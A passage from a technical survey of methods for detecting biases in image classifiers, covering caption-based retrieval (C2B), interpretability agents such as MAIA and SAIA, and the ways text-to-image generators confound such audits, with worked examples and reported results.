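C2B finds two to five times as many annotated biases as Bias-to-Text, although it uses no labelled images. Results for the two larger ResNets are similar to those for ResNet-50.

On ImageNet-X, however, hits and false hits are about equally common for both methods. When C2B finds an annotated bias there, it gets the direction right about half the time, which is about what chance would give. On CelebA, it gets 64% of directions right using Bing and 58% using CC12M.

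The annotations may be part of the problem. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so a factor may appear in just two or three of them, and one answer that is right or wrong by chance can reverse the direction of the annotated bias. CelebA has far more images for most attributes, which makes its annotated biases more reliable.

About 68% of the biases that C2B reports on CelebA, and 82% on ImageNet-X, have no counterpart in the annotations. The supplement to *Classifier-to-Bias* lists them as new biases and reports that inspection and LLaVA's answers support some of them. But the threshold is so easy to cross by chance that it will also produce many apparent discoveries.

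LLaVA also does not reliably detect every attribute. In a separate test, it recognised 85% of the ImageNet-X factors that were present in an image, but also wrongly reported about 70% of those that were absent. It was more accurate on CelebA's attributes, correctly judging 75% of those present and 77% of those absent.

### When the photographs do not match the captions

C2B's scores also depend on whether the photographs show what the captions describe. Suppose a classifier's true accuracy is 0.90 for birdhouses in gardens and 0.60 for birdhouses near windows. If a quarter of the photographs retrieved for each setting show the other setting, the measured accuracies are 0.825 and 0.675, and the difference shrinks from 0.30 to 0.15.

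A photograph without a birdhouse causes a different error. C2B counts any answer other than "birdhouse" as a mistake, so if five of the twenty photographs for "near a window" contain no birdhouse, even a perfect classifier may score only 0.75. C2B can then report a bias that the classifier does not have.

Guimard and colleagues first tested CLIP's retrieval on labelled images. When they retrieved only the best matches for combinations of attributes in CelebA, just over 40% were correct. On ImageNet-X, over 80% of the best matches showed the right factor and over 70% the right class, but this test did not require both at once. They then had LLaVA check the photographs that C2B actually used:

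| Task | Source | Right class | Right value | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Bing | 78% | 60% | 46% |
| Faces | CC12M | 68% | 64% | 42% |
| ImageNet | Bing | 89% | 49% | 43% |
| ImageNet | CC12M | 78% | 50% | 38% |

LLaVA's mistakes affect these figures, but more than half the photographs seem to lack either the class or the value. Retrieval is hard partly because vision-language models often handle combinations poorly, such as a particular object with a particular shape.

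To test whether the unfamiliar style of web photographs was also a problem, Guimard and colleagues retrieved images from CelebA and ImageNet instead of the web. The results hardly changed. When they also restricted retrieval to images with the correct class label, agreement with LLaVA rose to 0.32 on CelebA and to between 0.40 and 0.48 on ImageNet, which suggests that photographs of the wrong object had caused many errors. Some of the increase may have occurred because both sets of scores now came from the same collection of images.

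On ImageNet, the restriction also reduced hits to between 3% and 5%, and false hits were about as common. Each class has 50 images, so three sets of 20 must overlap. This makes their accuracies more similar, and fewer differences cross the threshold.

Some of the strongest biases that C2B reports are clearly mistakes. For several ImageNet classes, the language model proposed the presence of the object itself as an attribute. C2B then reported, for example, that classifiers recognise lighthouses better in pictures that contain a lighthouse. For the CelebA attribute "young", the language model proposed age. Neither meets the definition of a bias, because the attribute is part of what the class means. Guimard and colleagues suggest filtering out such proposals.

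Other results are harder to dismiss but look suspicious. All four ImageNet classifiers appeared to recognise Norwich terriers much better in blurred photographs than in sharp ones. This agreement is weak evidence of a shared bias, because all four received the same photographs. If the search for sharply focused Norwich terriers returned other dogs, every classifier would seem to have the same fault. Looking through the 20 photographs would probably show whether this happened.

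### Biases that the language model does not propose

Better retrieval would not help with most of the misses, because C2B can only test attributes that its language model proposes, however strongly the classifier depends on others. On CelebA, the language model never proposed 71% of the annotated biases, while retrieval and scoring accounted for only about another 10%. On ImageNet-X, the language model failed to propose about 67%.

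These figures depend on how strictly the evaluation matches words. Guimard and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.9. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 reduced misses on CelebA with Bing from 81% to 60%, but raised false hits from 7% to 17%, partly because words with opposite meanings can have similar vectors. For example, "pale skin" and "skin tone: dark" have a similarity of 0.88, so the looser rule treats them as the same bias.

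Methods that start from errors can find a cue that nobody thought of, if it appears in the labelled images. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) combines this approach with a language model. It maps the classifier's internal activations into the space of a model like CLIP, then subtracts the average for misclassified images of a class from the average for correctly classified ones. The difference points towards features associated with correct classification. *LADDER* retrieves the 100 or 200 sentences closest to this difference from a collection of captions or medical reports, and GPT-4o uses them to write hypotheses. To test a hypothesis, *LADDER* compares the classifier's error rates on images with and without the proposed attribute.

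In *LADDER*'s clearest example, a chest X-ray classifier recognised a collapsed lung in about 98% of patients with a chest tube but only 31% of those without one. Doctors insert these tubes to treat the condition, so the classifier missed most patients who had not yet had this treatment. Someone with no medical knowledge might not have thought to test for tubes, but the reports mentioned them often.

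Ghosh and colleagues also gave the language model data stored with mammograms, such as the patient's age and the image format. The classifier's accuracy was 19.5 percentage points higher for patients over 70 than for the rest. C2B's language model could also propose age or scanner type, but an image search may be unable to find suitable photographs if the attribute isn't visible.

*LADDER*, however, needs access to labelled images, a suitable collection of text and the classifier's internal activations. *CUBIC* (2025), another recent method, doesn't need examples of failure or a list of candidate biases, but it also relies on internal representations.

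Both approaches depend on other models to explain what they find. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a CelebA classifier that sorts faces by sex. For a group of misclassified women, Bias-to-Text returned the keyword "native", which does not explain the errors and could lead someone to blame the women's ethnicity. *CB-SLICE* avoids captions by using a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named concepts, such as "blond hair", and then computes the class from them. This links an explanation directly to the prediction, but an auditor cannot apply the method to an ordinary classifier without training a new model on concept labels.

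In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how well the two sources of hypotheses complement each other for object detectors, which locate objects in an image as well as naming them. A language model proposed some reasons for failure from general knowledge, such as a bicycle lying on the ground, and derived others from descriptions of the images. For each known type of failure, the researchers checked how many of the ten best-matching examples belonged to it. The share was 62% with hypotheses from general knowledge, 21% with those from the images, and 73% with both. Only 14% of the hypotheses overlapped, so the images supplied ideas that general knowledge had missed.

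Zhang and colleagues also replaced the yes-or-no label for each attribute with a score for how well an image matches the hypothesis. They keep a hypothesis only if errors become more common as the match gets stronger. C2B could use the same check to reject some chance findings, because it would no longer treat poor and good matches alike.

C2B also proposes all its biases before testing any, so it never follows up a surprising result for birdhouses near windows by asking about lighting or reflections. The agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) revises its hypotheses after each experiment.

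## SAIA: an agent that tests its own explanations

An agent here is a language model that can run other programs and use their output to choose its next step. SAIA, short for self-reflective automated interpretability agent, investigates image classifiers this way and checks its conclusion on new images before returning it.

### MAIA, the predecessor

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann et al., 2024) describes MAIA, an agent built from the vision-language model GPT-4V. To find out what a unit responds to, MAIA writes a short Python program that generates or edits images and submits them to the network. It reads the activations, then writes the next program. The researchers tested it on 85 artificial units whose behaviour they knew. Crowd workers preferred MAIA's descriptions in 53% of comparisons with those of human experts and in 73% of comparisons with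 those of MILAN, an earlier model that describes the images with the highest activations.

MAIA also helped to remove a bias from a network trained to recognise four dog breeds, each usually shown against its own kind of background. MAIA examined 50 of the network's units and kept 22 that seemed to respond to a breed whatever the background. A simple classifier trained on these 22 units was 83.7% accurate on test images with different backgrounds, compared with 73.1% for the original network. A standard statistical method that chose 22 units from the same biased data reached 75.7%. Rott Shaham and colleagues warn that MAIA needs human supervision, because it tends to favour its existing hypothesis and to draw conclusions from too few images.

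### How SAIA investigates a classifier

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues presented SAIA at NeurIPS in 2025, in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*. The agent is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which combines the following actions in Python programs:

| Action | Result | Needs a collection of images? |
|---|---|---|
| Query the classifier | a score for each submitted image | no |
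| Fetch top-scoring images | the 15 ImageNet images with the highest scores | yes |
| Generate | new images from written prompts | no |
| Edit | a copy of an image with something changed | no |
| Summarise | a description of what several images have in common | no |
| Display | a record of images and scores for later steps | no |

SAIA is therefore gradient-free and works with black-box access, but it still uses data. An auditor could leave out the second action, though the results would probably be somewhat worse. When Rott Shaham and colleagues removed the same action from MAIA, its descriptions became less accurate on average but were still useful. Removing the ability to generate images had a similar effect.

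Editing allows the closest comparisons, because most of the image can stay the same. SAIA might change the colour of a suit and see whether the score changes. Its instructions are to request replacements instead of removals. Rott Shaham and colleagues adopted this rule for MAIA because their editing model sometimes failed to follow instructions, and "replace the bowtie with a plain shirt" was a safer request than "remove the bowtie".

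In one investigation, SAIA studied a classifier that recognises teddy bears. It first concluded that the classifier relied on educational settings, then tested this conclusion on new images, six of which appear in Li and colleagues' poster. The three bears in educational settings should have scored high. Two did, at 0.72 and 0.78, but the third scored 0.41, lower than all three bears in other settings, which scored 0.47, 0.47 and 0.44.

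SAIA then compared the images with their scores. Images of a child playing or interacting with a bear scored highest. Educational settings without people scored only moderately, and changing the surroundings of a bear on its own made little difference. SAIA therefore changed its hypothesis from "educational settings" to "child interaction". This seems closer to the truth, since Li and colleagues had built one of their teddy bear classifiers to depend on the presence of young people.

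A second example on the poster includes SAIA's final conclusion. SAIA first concluded that a suit classifier relied on corporate settings, but this explanation failed the check. It then tested the viewing angle and the wearer's gender, and concluded that the classifier relied on a man wearing the suit. In the new check, the images shown on the poster scored between 0.65 and 0.75 if they included men, and between 0.17 and 0.27 if they did not.

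### The self-check and the predictiveness score

The check has five steps:

1. A separate language model writes ten prompts that include both the object and the suspected attribute, and ten that include the object without the attribute. Other details vary within each group.
2. An image generator produces an image from each prompt.
3. The classifier scores the images.
4. If the average scores of the two groups differ by more than a set threshold, SAIA returns its explanation.
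5. Otherwise, SAIA receives the images, prompts and scores, together with ten top-scoring real images. It writes new hypotheses and starts another round of experiments.

SAIA usually stops after two to four rounds. If no explanation has passed after ten rounds, it returns the one that best matched the classifier's behaviour. According to Li and colleagues, ten rounds cost about $3 and each round takes 10 to 20 minutes.

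To compare SAIA with other methods, they use a similar test called the predictiveness score. It also uses ten images that should score high according to the explanation and ten that should score low. A threshold divides the classifier's actual scores into high and low. The predictiveness score is then

(predicted-high images that score high + predicted-low images that score low) / 20.

Here is an invented set of 20 images for the explanation "the classifier relies on educational settings", with a threshold of 0.5:

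| Prediction | Classifier's scores | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.78, 0.72, 0.70, 0.66, 0.61, 0.58, 0.47, 0.44, 0.41, 0.38 | 6 |
| Low | 0.62, 0.55, 0.47, 0.47, 0.44, 0.39, 0.36, 0.31, 0.28, 0.22 | 8 |

The predictiveness score is 14/20, or 0.70. If "child interaction" predicted nine images correctly in each group, it would score 0.90. The score also depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, the images in the table would give a score of only 0.60.

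With 20 images, an explanation that is no better than a coin toss scores 0.50 on average, but it reaches at least 0.70 about 6% of the time. The best of ten such explanations does so about 45% of the time. An auditor who picks the best of several explanations should therefore retest that one on new images.

### What images without the attribute add

Suppose that two bird classifiers give these invented scores:

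| Image | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Bird on a beach | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Bird in a forest | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Beach without a bird | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The same image may score highest for both classifiers, so a method that looks only for high scores could report "beach" for both, although B hardly depends on it. The bird in the forest reveals the difference, but the empty beach doesn't, because neither classifier detects a bird there.

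SAIA's second group of images is informative because SAIA chooses them by their content before measuring their scores. If birds in forests score as high as birds on beaches, the explanation was wrong. Low scores alone would not make the group informative, because the theorem of Geirhos and colleagues applies even if someone knows the lowest-scoring image as well as the highest.

Researchers who describe internal units face the same problem. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) reports that a measure based only on strongly activating images fails simple sanity checks. If a unit responds only to dogs, for example, the description "animals" fits every image that strongly activates it, and only images of other animals would show that the description is too broad. Comparing the most strongly activating images with random ones also fails the checks. SAIA's comparison is stricter because every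 image in the low group should contain the object.

An explanation can still pass if it includes unnecessary details. Suppose SAIA's explanation is that a teddy bear classifier relies on "a child holding the bear in a classroom", but only the child matters. If the low group shows bears alone on shelves, the two groups will separate clearly. An image of a child holding a bear in a park would expose the mistake. The check therefore depends on how well the language model chooses near misses. It also depends on the image generator, which may change other things along with the attribute.

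### A benchmark of planted biases

To measure whether SAIA finds the right attribute, Li and colleagues built 130 classifiers with known dependences of 18 types:

| Group | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Object | five colours, two materials | a bus classifier that prefers red buses |
| Context | six settings, and the object's state | a keyboard classifier that prefers keyboards in use |
| Demographic | female, male, young, old | an apron classifier that prefers women wearing aprons |
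| Counterfactual demographic | the same four, paired with different objects | an apron classifier that prefers men wearing aprons |

These classifiers combine two existing models rather than being trained on biased data. An object detector, Grounding DINO, looks for the object and returns a score. An attribute detector then checks whether the chosen attribute is present. For objects and settings, the attribute detector is SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, and for age and gender it is a classifier associated with the FairFace dataset.

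Let O(x) be the object detector's score for image x. The combined classifier returns:

- a random number between 0 and 0.1 if there is no object;
- O(x) if the object and the attribute are both present;
- (1 − α) O(x) if the object is present without the attribute.

The number α sets the strength of the dependence. Suppose a bird classifier depends on beaches, and its object detector gives a score of 0.80 to a bird in a forest. With α = 0.5 the classifier returns 0.40, and with α = 0.9 it returns 0.08, which is about what it returns for an image with no bird.

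The paper describes this rule inconsistently. Its main text calls α the multiplier, so larger values would weaken the dependence, but it also says larger values mean stronger dependence. In the appendix, α = 1 means no reduction. The formula above is from the poster and matches the experiments, which use 0.9 for the strong dependence and 0.5 for the weaker one.

Every classifier built this way has a known bias, whereas a network trained on Waterbirds may also have learned others. But even the true description of that bias will make some wrong predictions, because a "beach" is whatever SigLIP, the attribute detector, recognises as one. Li and colleagues also calculated predictiveness scores for the true descriptions, as an upper limit for the other methods.

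### Results on the benchmark

Li and colleagues compared SAIA with three other methods. The first follows MILAN and describes the top-scoring images without further experiments. The second is an agent like MAIA, with the same tools and language model as SAIA but no self-check. The third runs ten such agents independently and keeps the explanation with the highest predictiveness score.

SAIA had higher predictiveness scores than all three, for both strong and weak dependences. Its scores generally rose over successive rounds and approached those of the true descriptions. SAIA usually needs only two to four rounds, so the comparison with ten agents shows that its advantage doesn't come just from having more attempts.

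The predictiveness score is very similar to the check that SAIA uses to improve its explanations, so it may favour SAIA. To avoid this problem, a second evaluation had GPT-4 read the true description and two candidate explanations, then choose the candidate closer in meaning. With α = 0.9, GPT-4 chose SAIA's explanation in 59% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the other method. SAIA's lead is clear but modest, even over the method without experiments. GPT-4 chose SAIA's explanation less often when the dependence was weaker.

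SAIA also had lower predictiveness scores on the counterfactual demographic classifiers, although these scores improved over the rounds too. Li and colleagues suggest that the language model's expectations limit the hypotheses it considers and make it favour confirming evidence. The image generator may contribute, since it almost always produced a man when prompted for a person wearing a tie. Some of SAIA's success on the ordinary demographic classifiers may therefore come from guessing familiar stereotypes, so the counterfactual results are a better guide to how it would handle an unexpected bias.

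The benchmark doesn't include classifiers without a planted bias, so it can't show how often SAIA raises a false alarm. This matters because SAIA is instructed to find a bias and returns its best explanation even if none passes the check. An auditor should treat an explanation that never passed as a guess. Running SAIA on the object detectors before adding any dependence would give a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate.

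### Two attributes at once

A classifier may depend on more than one attribute. Li and colleagues built ten further classifiers to test this. Five return a full score only if two attributes are both present, and the other five do so if either one is present. For a bench classifier that depends on wood and beaches, the two rules work like this:

| Rule | Wooden, on a beach | Wooden, elsewhere | Metal, on a beach | Metal, elsewhere |
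|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed (AND) | high | low | low | low |
| Either is enough (OR) | high | high | high | low |

Under the AND rule, changing either attribute of a wooden bench on a beach lowers the score. Under the OR rule, changing only one has no effect, so each attribute seems irrelevant. To find that both matter, an agent has to start from a metal bench away from the beach and add one attribute at a time.

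| Rule | Method | Found both | Found one | Found neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | SAIA | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| AND | Agent without self-check | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| OR | SAIA | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| OR | Agent without self-check | 0% | 40% | 60% |

Each classifier accounts for 20%, so the percentages are very rough. The self-check seems to help most under the AND rule, where an explanation that names only one attribute leads to many wrong predictions. For example, if SAIA reported only "wooden benches", wooden benches in parks would score low.

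Li and colleagues think SAIA does badly under the OR rule because it stops after finding one attribute. That can explain only one of its four failures, since it found neither attribute in the other three. They also observe that SAIA sometimes names an attribute that merely accompanies the right one, and this fits the results better. For the bench classifier, SAIA reported a preference for traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings. Such benches are often wooden, so the explanation could predict many scores correctly without naming either attribute.

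### Findings on CLIP and YOLOv8

Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on two widely used models, CLIP and the object detector YOLOv8. They used CLIP as a classifier by comparing each image with a phrase such as "a picture of a scientist". For YOLOv8, they used its score for the chosen object. SAIA reported that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists. It also reported that YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians and gives higher scores to cyclists seen from behind or at 45 degrees.

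They then selected real images with and without each attribute. The table gives the average scores:

| Model | Object | Generated images: with / without | Real images: with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP | Scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| CLIP | Wine glass | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| YOLOv8 | Cyclist | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8 | Pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

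All five differences have the same direction in real images as in generated ones, but their sizes change. The gap shrinks from 0.05 to 0.02 for teachers and from 0.06 to 0.01 for wine glasses, but doubles for pedestrians. Generated images can therefore reveal the direction of a bias without showing how large it is in practice. The gaps of 0.02 and 0.01 are small enough that they could be due to chance, and the averages alone don't show how much the scores vary between images.

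The pedestrian result is the most worrying, because a car most needs to detect people who cross the road where drivers don't expect them. But pedestrians away from crosswalks may also be smaller or partly hidden in photographs, and SAIA's full explanation also mentions people walking in side view. Editing the crosswalk out of a photograph while leaving the pedestrian unchanged could isolate the crosswalk's effect.

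The result for teachers is harder to call a bias. Unlike a scientist, who may wear a lab coat, a teacher photographed in a park looks like anyone else, so the classroom is reasonable evidence of the occupation. Li and colleagues say that SAIA's purpose is to find dependences, and they leave the user to judge whether those are harmful.

### Agents since SAIA

Researchers continued to develop such agents in 2026, mostly to describe internal units. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a compact version of MAIA that runs on local vision-language models and must answer after 25 rounds. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) extends the approach to neurons in monkeys' visual cortex. The agent works with digital twins, computer models that predict the neurons' responses, so it can test far more images than a researcher could show an animal. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) adds a step to verify unit descriptions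 because a plausible description may not match what the unit does.

Zaigrajew and colleagues doubt that an agent needs so much freedom. They criticise MAIA and OpenMAIA, a version built on openly available models, as complex and hard to interpret. Their method, LINE, follows a fixed sequence of steps and uses a much smaller language model. Their main experiments don't include either agent, so they don't show which approach finds better descriptions.

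*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes some of the researchers behind MAIA and SAIA, tested the value of this freedom more directly. The team built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 to explain parts of language models. They compared it with a one-shot method, in which the same model wrote its explanation in a single pass from a fixed set of experimental results. The agent averaged 14.2 tool calls per part, but its explanations matched those of human experts about as often as the one-shot explanations did. For at least one of the six tasks, Claude also seemed to have memorised the published answer.

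These experiments used language models, so the result may not apply to image classifiers, but it suggests a comparison that the SAIA experiments lack. The MILAN-style method received only top-scoring images, while SAIA also saw the scores of many generated and edited ones. SAIA may have done better because it chose its own experiments or because it had more evidence. Giving a language model a fixed set of images with and without common attributes, and asking it for one explanation, would help to separate these two possible causes.

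## How to tell the classifier's bias from the image generator's

Most of these methods, whether a fixed procedure or an agent chooses the experiments, end with a prompt or a few words that led to high scores. The classifier may be responding to what the words name, to a combination of things in the images, or to something the generator added that the prompt did not mention.

### Two classifiers with the same best prompt

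A theorem by Geirhos and colleagues implies that two classifiers can share the same best prompt and still respond very differently to other prompts. Suppose classifier A gives a high "waterbird" score to any picture of water, while classifier B does so only when the picture also contains a bird. The table shows invented average scores for four prompts.

| | On a lake | In a field |
|---|---|---|
| A duck | A: 0.95, B: 0.95 | A: 0.08, B: 0.08 |
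| No animal | A: 0.90, B: 0.10 | A: 0.05, B: 0.05 |

"A duck on a lake" is the best prompt for both classifiers and "an empty field" is the worst, so a search that returned both extremes would give the same result for A and B. "A duck in a field" doesn't separate them either. Only "an empty lake" does, with scores of 0.90 and 0.10. A third classifier that recognises ducks anywhere could have the same best and worst prompts, but "a duck in a field" would distinguish it from A and B.

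SAIA's self-check would not reveal the difference between classifiers A and B, because every image in it should contain the object. It would compare ducks on lakes with ducks elsewhere and correctly show that both classifiers depend on water. UNBOX tests something like an empty lake when it scores the word "lake" alone, but it has no matching test of a duck away from water.

Testing every combination of attributes takes four queries for two attributes but 1,024 for ten. An auditor could instead start from the best prompt and remove one attribute at a time, which takes eleven queries for ten attributes. This would miss cases where either of two attributes is enough for the classifier, as with the wood-or-beach benches in the SAIA experiments.

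### Snow behind the husky

These comparisons also assume that the generator draws only what the prompt describes. Suppose a generator puts snow in every image for "a husky" and in 80% of the images for "a husky on grass". Classifier D recognises the dog and gives every husky 0.90. Classifier S gives a husky 0.90 in snow but 0.20 without it.

| Images | Share with snow | Classifier D | Classifier S |
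|---|---|---|---|
| "a husky" | 100% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| "a husky on grass" | 80% | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| "a husky on grass", only the images without snow | 0% | 0.90 | 0.20 |

In the first row, a captioning model would list snow in every high-scoring image for both classifiers. An auditor who counted words in the captions would wrongly report that D depends on snow.

The second row shows the opposite error. Changing the prompt lowers S's score by only 0.14, although removing the snow would lower it by 0.70. If nothing else in the images changes, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by the change in the share of images with snow, here 0.70 × (1.00 − 0.80) = 0.14. The third row avoids this error by sorting the images by what they contain instead of by their prompts, but a person or another model has to check each image for snow.

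The generator can also add a husky when the prompt mentions only snow. Suppose it does so in 30% of its images for the single word "snow", and that D gives those images 0.90 and the others 0.01. UNBOX scores each word on one image, so "snow" would score 0.90 in about three runs out of ten and could become one of D's descriptors, even though D would be responding to the dog.

### What generators add to a prompt

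Recent audits of text-to-image models show that such associations are common. *MINETHEGAP* (Cohen, Spingarn et al., 2025) uses a genetic algorithm to search for prompts that produce unusually uniform images. A language model first proposes 15 prompts of up to eight words. The generator makes 15 images for each prompt, and the language model writes 15 versions of the prompt that are more specific. The next 15 prompts are two altered versions of each of the five most biased prompts, plus five new ones.

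To measure bias, the algorithm computes the CLIP similarity S<sub>ij</sub> between version i and image j. The score is

½ (Q{max<sub>j</sub> S<sub>ij</sub>} + Q{max<sub>i</sub> S<sub>ij</sub>}) / mean(S),

where Q picks a low value from a list, in the experiments the fourth smallest of 15. The first term is low if some versions have no matching image, and the second if some images match no version. A lower score therefore means more bias. Here is an invented example for "a husky" with three versions and three images, all showing snow:

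| Version | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A husky in snow | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A husky on a beach | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| A husky in a living room | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

If Q takes the smallest value, it returns 0.24 for the versions' best matches and 0.32 for the images' best matches. Dividing their average, 0.28, by the mean similarity of 0.268 gives a score of 1.05. If each image showed a different setting, matching one version at 0.33 and the others at 0.24, the score would be 1.22.

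Cohen and colleagues ran the search 50 times on each of four generators. The missing concepts most often concerned the setting, as many classifier biases do. FLUX.1 Schnell, for example, always placed a playing dog on grass. In a user study, people compared images from the discovered prompts with images from random ones, and most of them found the random prompt's images more biased in only four of 40 comparisons. The generators could draw the missing alternatives when a prompt specified them, so an auditor can often override these defaults by naming another setting.

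Of the four generators, FLUX.1 Schnell was the most biased by this score and Stable Diffusion 1.4 the least. Carnemolla and colleagues used FLUX.1 Schnell for UNBOX and Stable Diffusion 1.4 for DEXTER. UNBOX's newer generator may therefore add more unrequested context than DEXTER's, but the ranking comes from prompts chosen to bring out bias and might differ for UNBOX's prompts. Cohen and colleagues also found that raising the guidance scale, which controls how closely the images follow the prompt, made three versions of Stable Diffusion more biased. Lowering it could give an auditor more varied backgrounds, but the images might fit the prompt less well.

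Small changes in wording can also change who appears in an image. Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, developed Bias-Guided Prompt Search to find neutral-sounding prompts that produce mostly one gender or race. A language model writes each prompt one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the search keeps the partial prompts with the highest values of

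log P(s) + λ log p(a | s).

P(s) is the language model's probability for prompt s, and it favours natural text. The term p(a | s) is the average probability that images from this prompt show attribute a, such as the presence of a man, and λ sets its weight. Small classifiers estimate p(a | s) from the generator's internal activations, so the search needs access to these activations but not to gradients. Someone auditing a classifier can usually get this access by choosing an openly available generator.

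Plitsis and colleagues wrote 100 prompts with each method, discarded those that revealed the gender, and generated ten images from each of the rest. The table shows how often the images showed the intended gender, for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and for a version that other researchers had fine-tuned to reduce bias.

| Prompts | Original: men | Original: women | Fine-tuned: men | Fine-tuned: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
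| Language model alone | 69% | 27% | 59% | 36% |
| Language model with instructions to favour this gender | 85% | 46% | 73% | 41% |
| Bias-Guided Prompt Search, λ = 100 | 91% | 66% | 76% | 42% |

Using a fine-tuned generator would therefore reduce the problem but not remove it. In one extreme example, adding "with intense focus" to a prompt for a scientist raised the share of men from 65% to 95%. The average for male-biased scientist prompts was 83%, compared with 69% for the language model alone. If a classifier responds to men, a prompt search could return "intense focus" as its descriptor, and the auditor would mistake the classifier's response to men for a response to intense focus.

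Audits of image generators also have measurement errors, because they usually rely on other models to judge the gender of the people in the images. Lyu (2025), in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, created a dataset of 6,000 images from three generators and evaluated seven gender-bias detectors. None fully captured the actual level of bias, and some overestimated it by up to 26.95%.

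An auditor who already has high-scoring images may want to know what they show that the prompt leaves out. To find this, Zheng and Fang (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, search for ten tokens that raise the prompt's average CLIP similarity to the images when added to it. Their genetic algorithm, EmbGA, works on the tokens' vectors. Crossover mixes the vectors of two candidates, and mutation moves a vector part of the way towards that of a random token. EmbGA then replaces each vector with the nearest real token before scoring. Changing the vectors in this way can alter the meaning less than swapping in a random token. A successful search on the husky images would return "snow".

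Zheng and Fang tested EmbGA on six hidden concepts. For one prompt, about a president writing a speech, the images showed a bald president in a red tie. Zheng and Fang had written such details into the prompts that produced the images, so the test measures whether the search can recover a known detail, not whether generators add details unprompted. A language model gave each recovered token 1 point if it named the concept explicitly, 0.5 if implicitly and 0 if it was unrelated.

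EmbGA had the highest average of the seven methods tested, but only 0.088, or less than one clearly relevant token in ten. Two methods in which a language model proposes the tokens averaged 0.077 with far fewer candidates. EmbGA took about eight minutes per run, while one of those two took more than four hours and the other more than seven. Zheng and Fang did not compare EmbGA with a captioning model, which may be an easier way to notice snow.

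### Checks that can exclude the generator

Repeating the search with the same generator would find snow behind the huskies again. DEXTER's tests with misleading starting words and added cues have the same weakness. SAIA's self-check is better in one respect, because D would give the same score to prompts with and without snow. But if prompts that mention snow also produce sleds, a classifier that responds to sleds will seem to depend on snow. Ruling this out requires images from another source.

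The easiest check is to use a second generator. The auditor only has to submit new images made from the final prompts, without repeating the whole search. If the score falls, the two sets of images differ in something that affects the classifier. If it stays high, the generators may share the same bias. Cohen and colleagues found that prompts chosen to bring out bias in one generator also produced fairly biased images in the other three, though each generator's images were most biased on its own prompts. Agreement between generators is therefore weaker evidence than disagreement.

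Editing one attribute of an image, such as replacing snow with grass, is meant to leave everything else the generator added unchanged. But the editing model is usually a generator too and can make unwanted changes. The auditor must also already suspect that snow affects the classifier.

Real photographs remove the generator from the test, but photographers also tend to show huskies in snow. The huskies on grass may be pets photographed from closer up, so a difference in scores could come from the framing. Guimard and colleagues also found it difficult to get the right photographs. Editing a real photograph combines the last two checks, because the original image didn't come from the generator and the edit changes as little as possible.

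### Images on which two classifiers disagree

Another way to control for the generator is to give the same image to two classifiers. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, in *DiG-IN*, a method from 2024, search for images that one classifier assigns to a class with high confidence and the other does not. For classifiers f and g and class y, they maximise

p<sub>f</sub>(y | x) − p<sub>g</sub>(y | x),

where x is an image from Stable Diffusion. The search starts with the prompt "a photograph of a" and the class name. It then uses gradients to adjust the generator's starting noise and a separate set of prompt vectors for each denoising step. It therefore needs the weights of both classifiers. An auditor with only output probabilities could use the same objective in a gradient-free search, though Augustin and colleagues did not test this.

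Snow in the image can't by itself explain a difference between D's and S's scores, because both classifiers receive the same image. To make D's score exceed S's, the search has to find a husky without snow, which the generator would rarely produce from the ordinary prompt. The method can't detect a dependence on snow that both classifiers share to the same extent, because removing the snow lowers both scores and creates no disagreement.

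One experiment compared CLIP, used as an ImageNet classifier, with a ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet. The search found four kinds of image that CLIP labelled with high confidence and ConvNeXt did not:

| CLIP's label | What the image showed |
|---|---|
| Waffle iron | waffles |
| Steel arch bridge | a stone arch bridge |
| Wooden spoon | a spoon on a wooden table |
| Space bar | the words "space bar", or a bar, against a background of outer space |

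Augustin and colleagues attribute these errors to CLIP's use of class names, since each image matches some of the words in the name. They checked this explanation on real photographs from LAION-5B, a large collection of web images. For two photographs of waffles, CLIP's confidence in "waffle iron" was 1.00 both times, while ConvNeXt's was 0.18 and 0.02. The result was less consistent for "a bar in space", where CLIP's confidence was 0.81 for one photograph and 0.40 for the other.

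Two photographs per error show that the error also occurs outside generated images, but not how often. The evidence for bridges is better because it includes a rate, with CLIP labelling 14% of ImageNet's validation photographs of viaducts as steel arch bridges.

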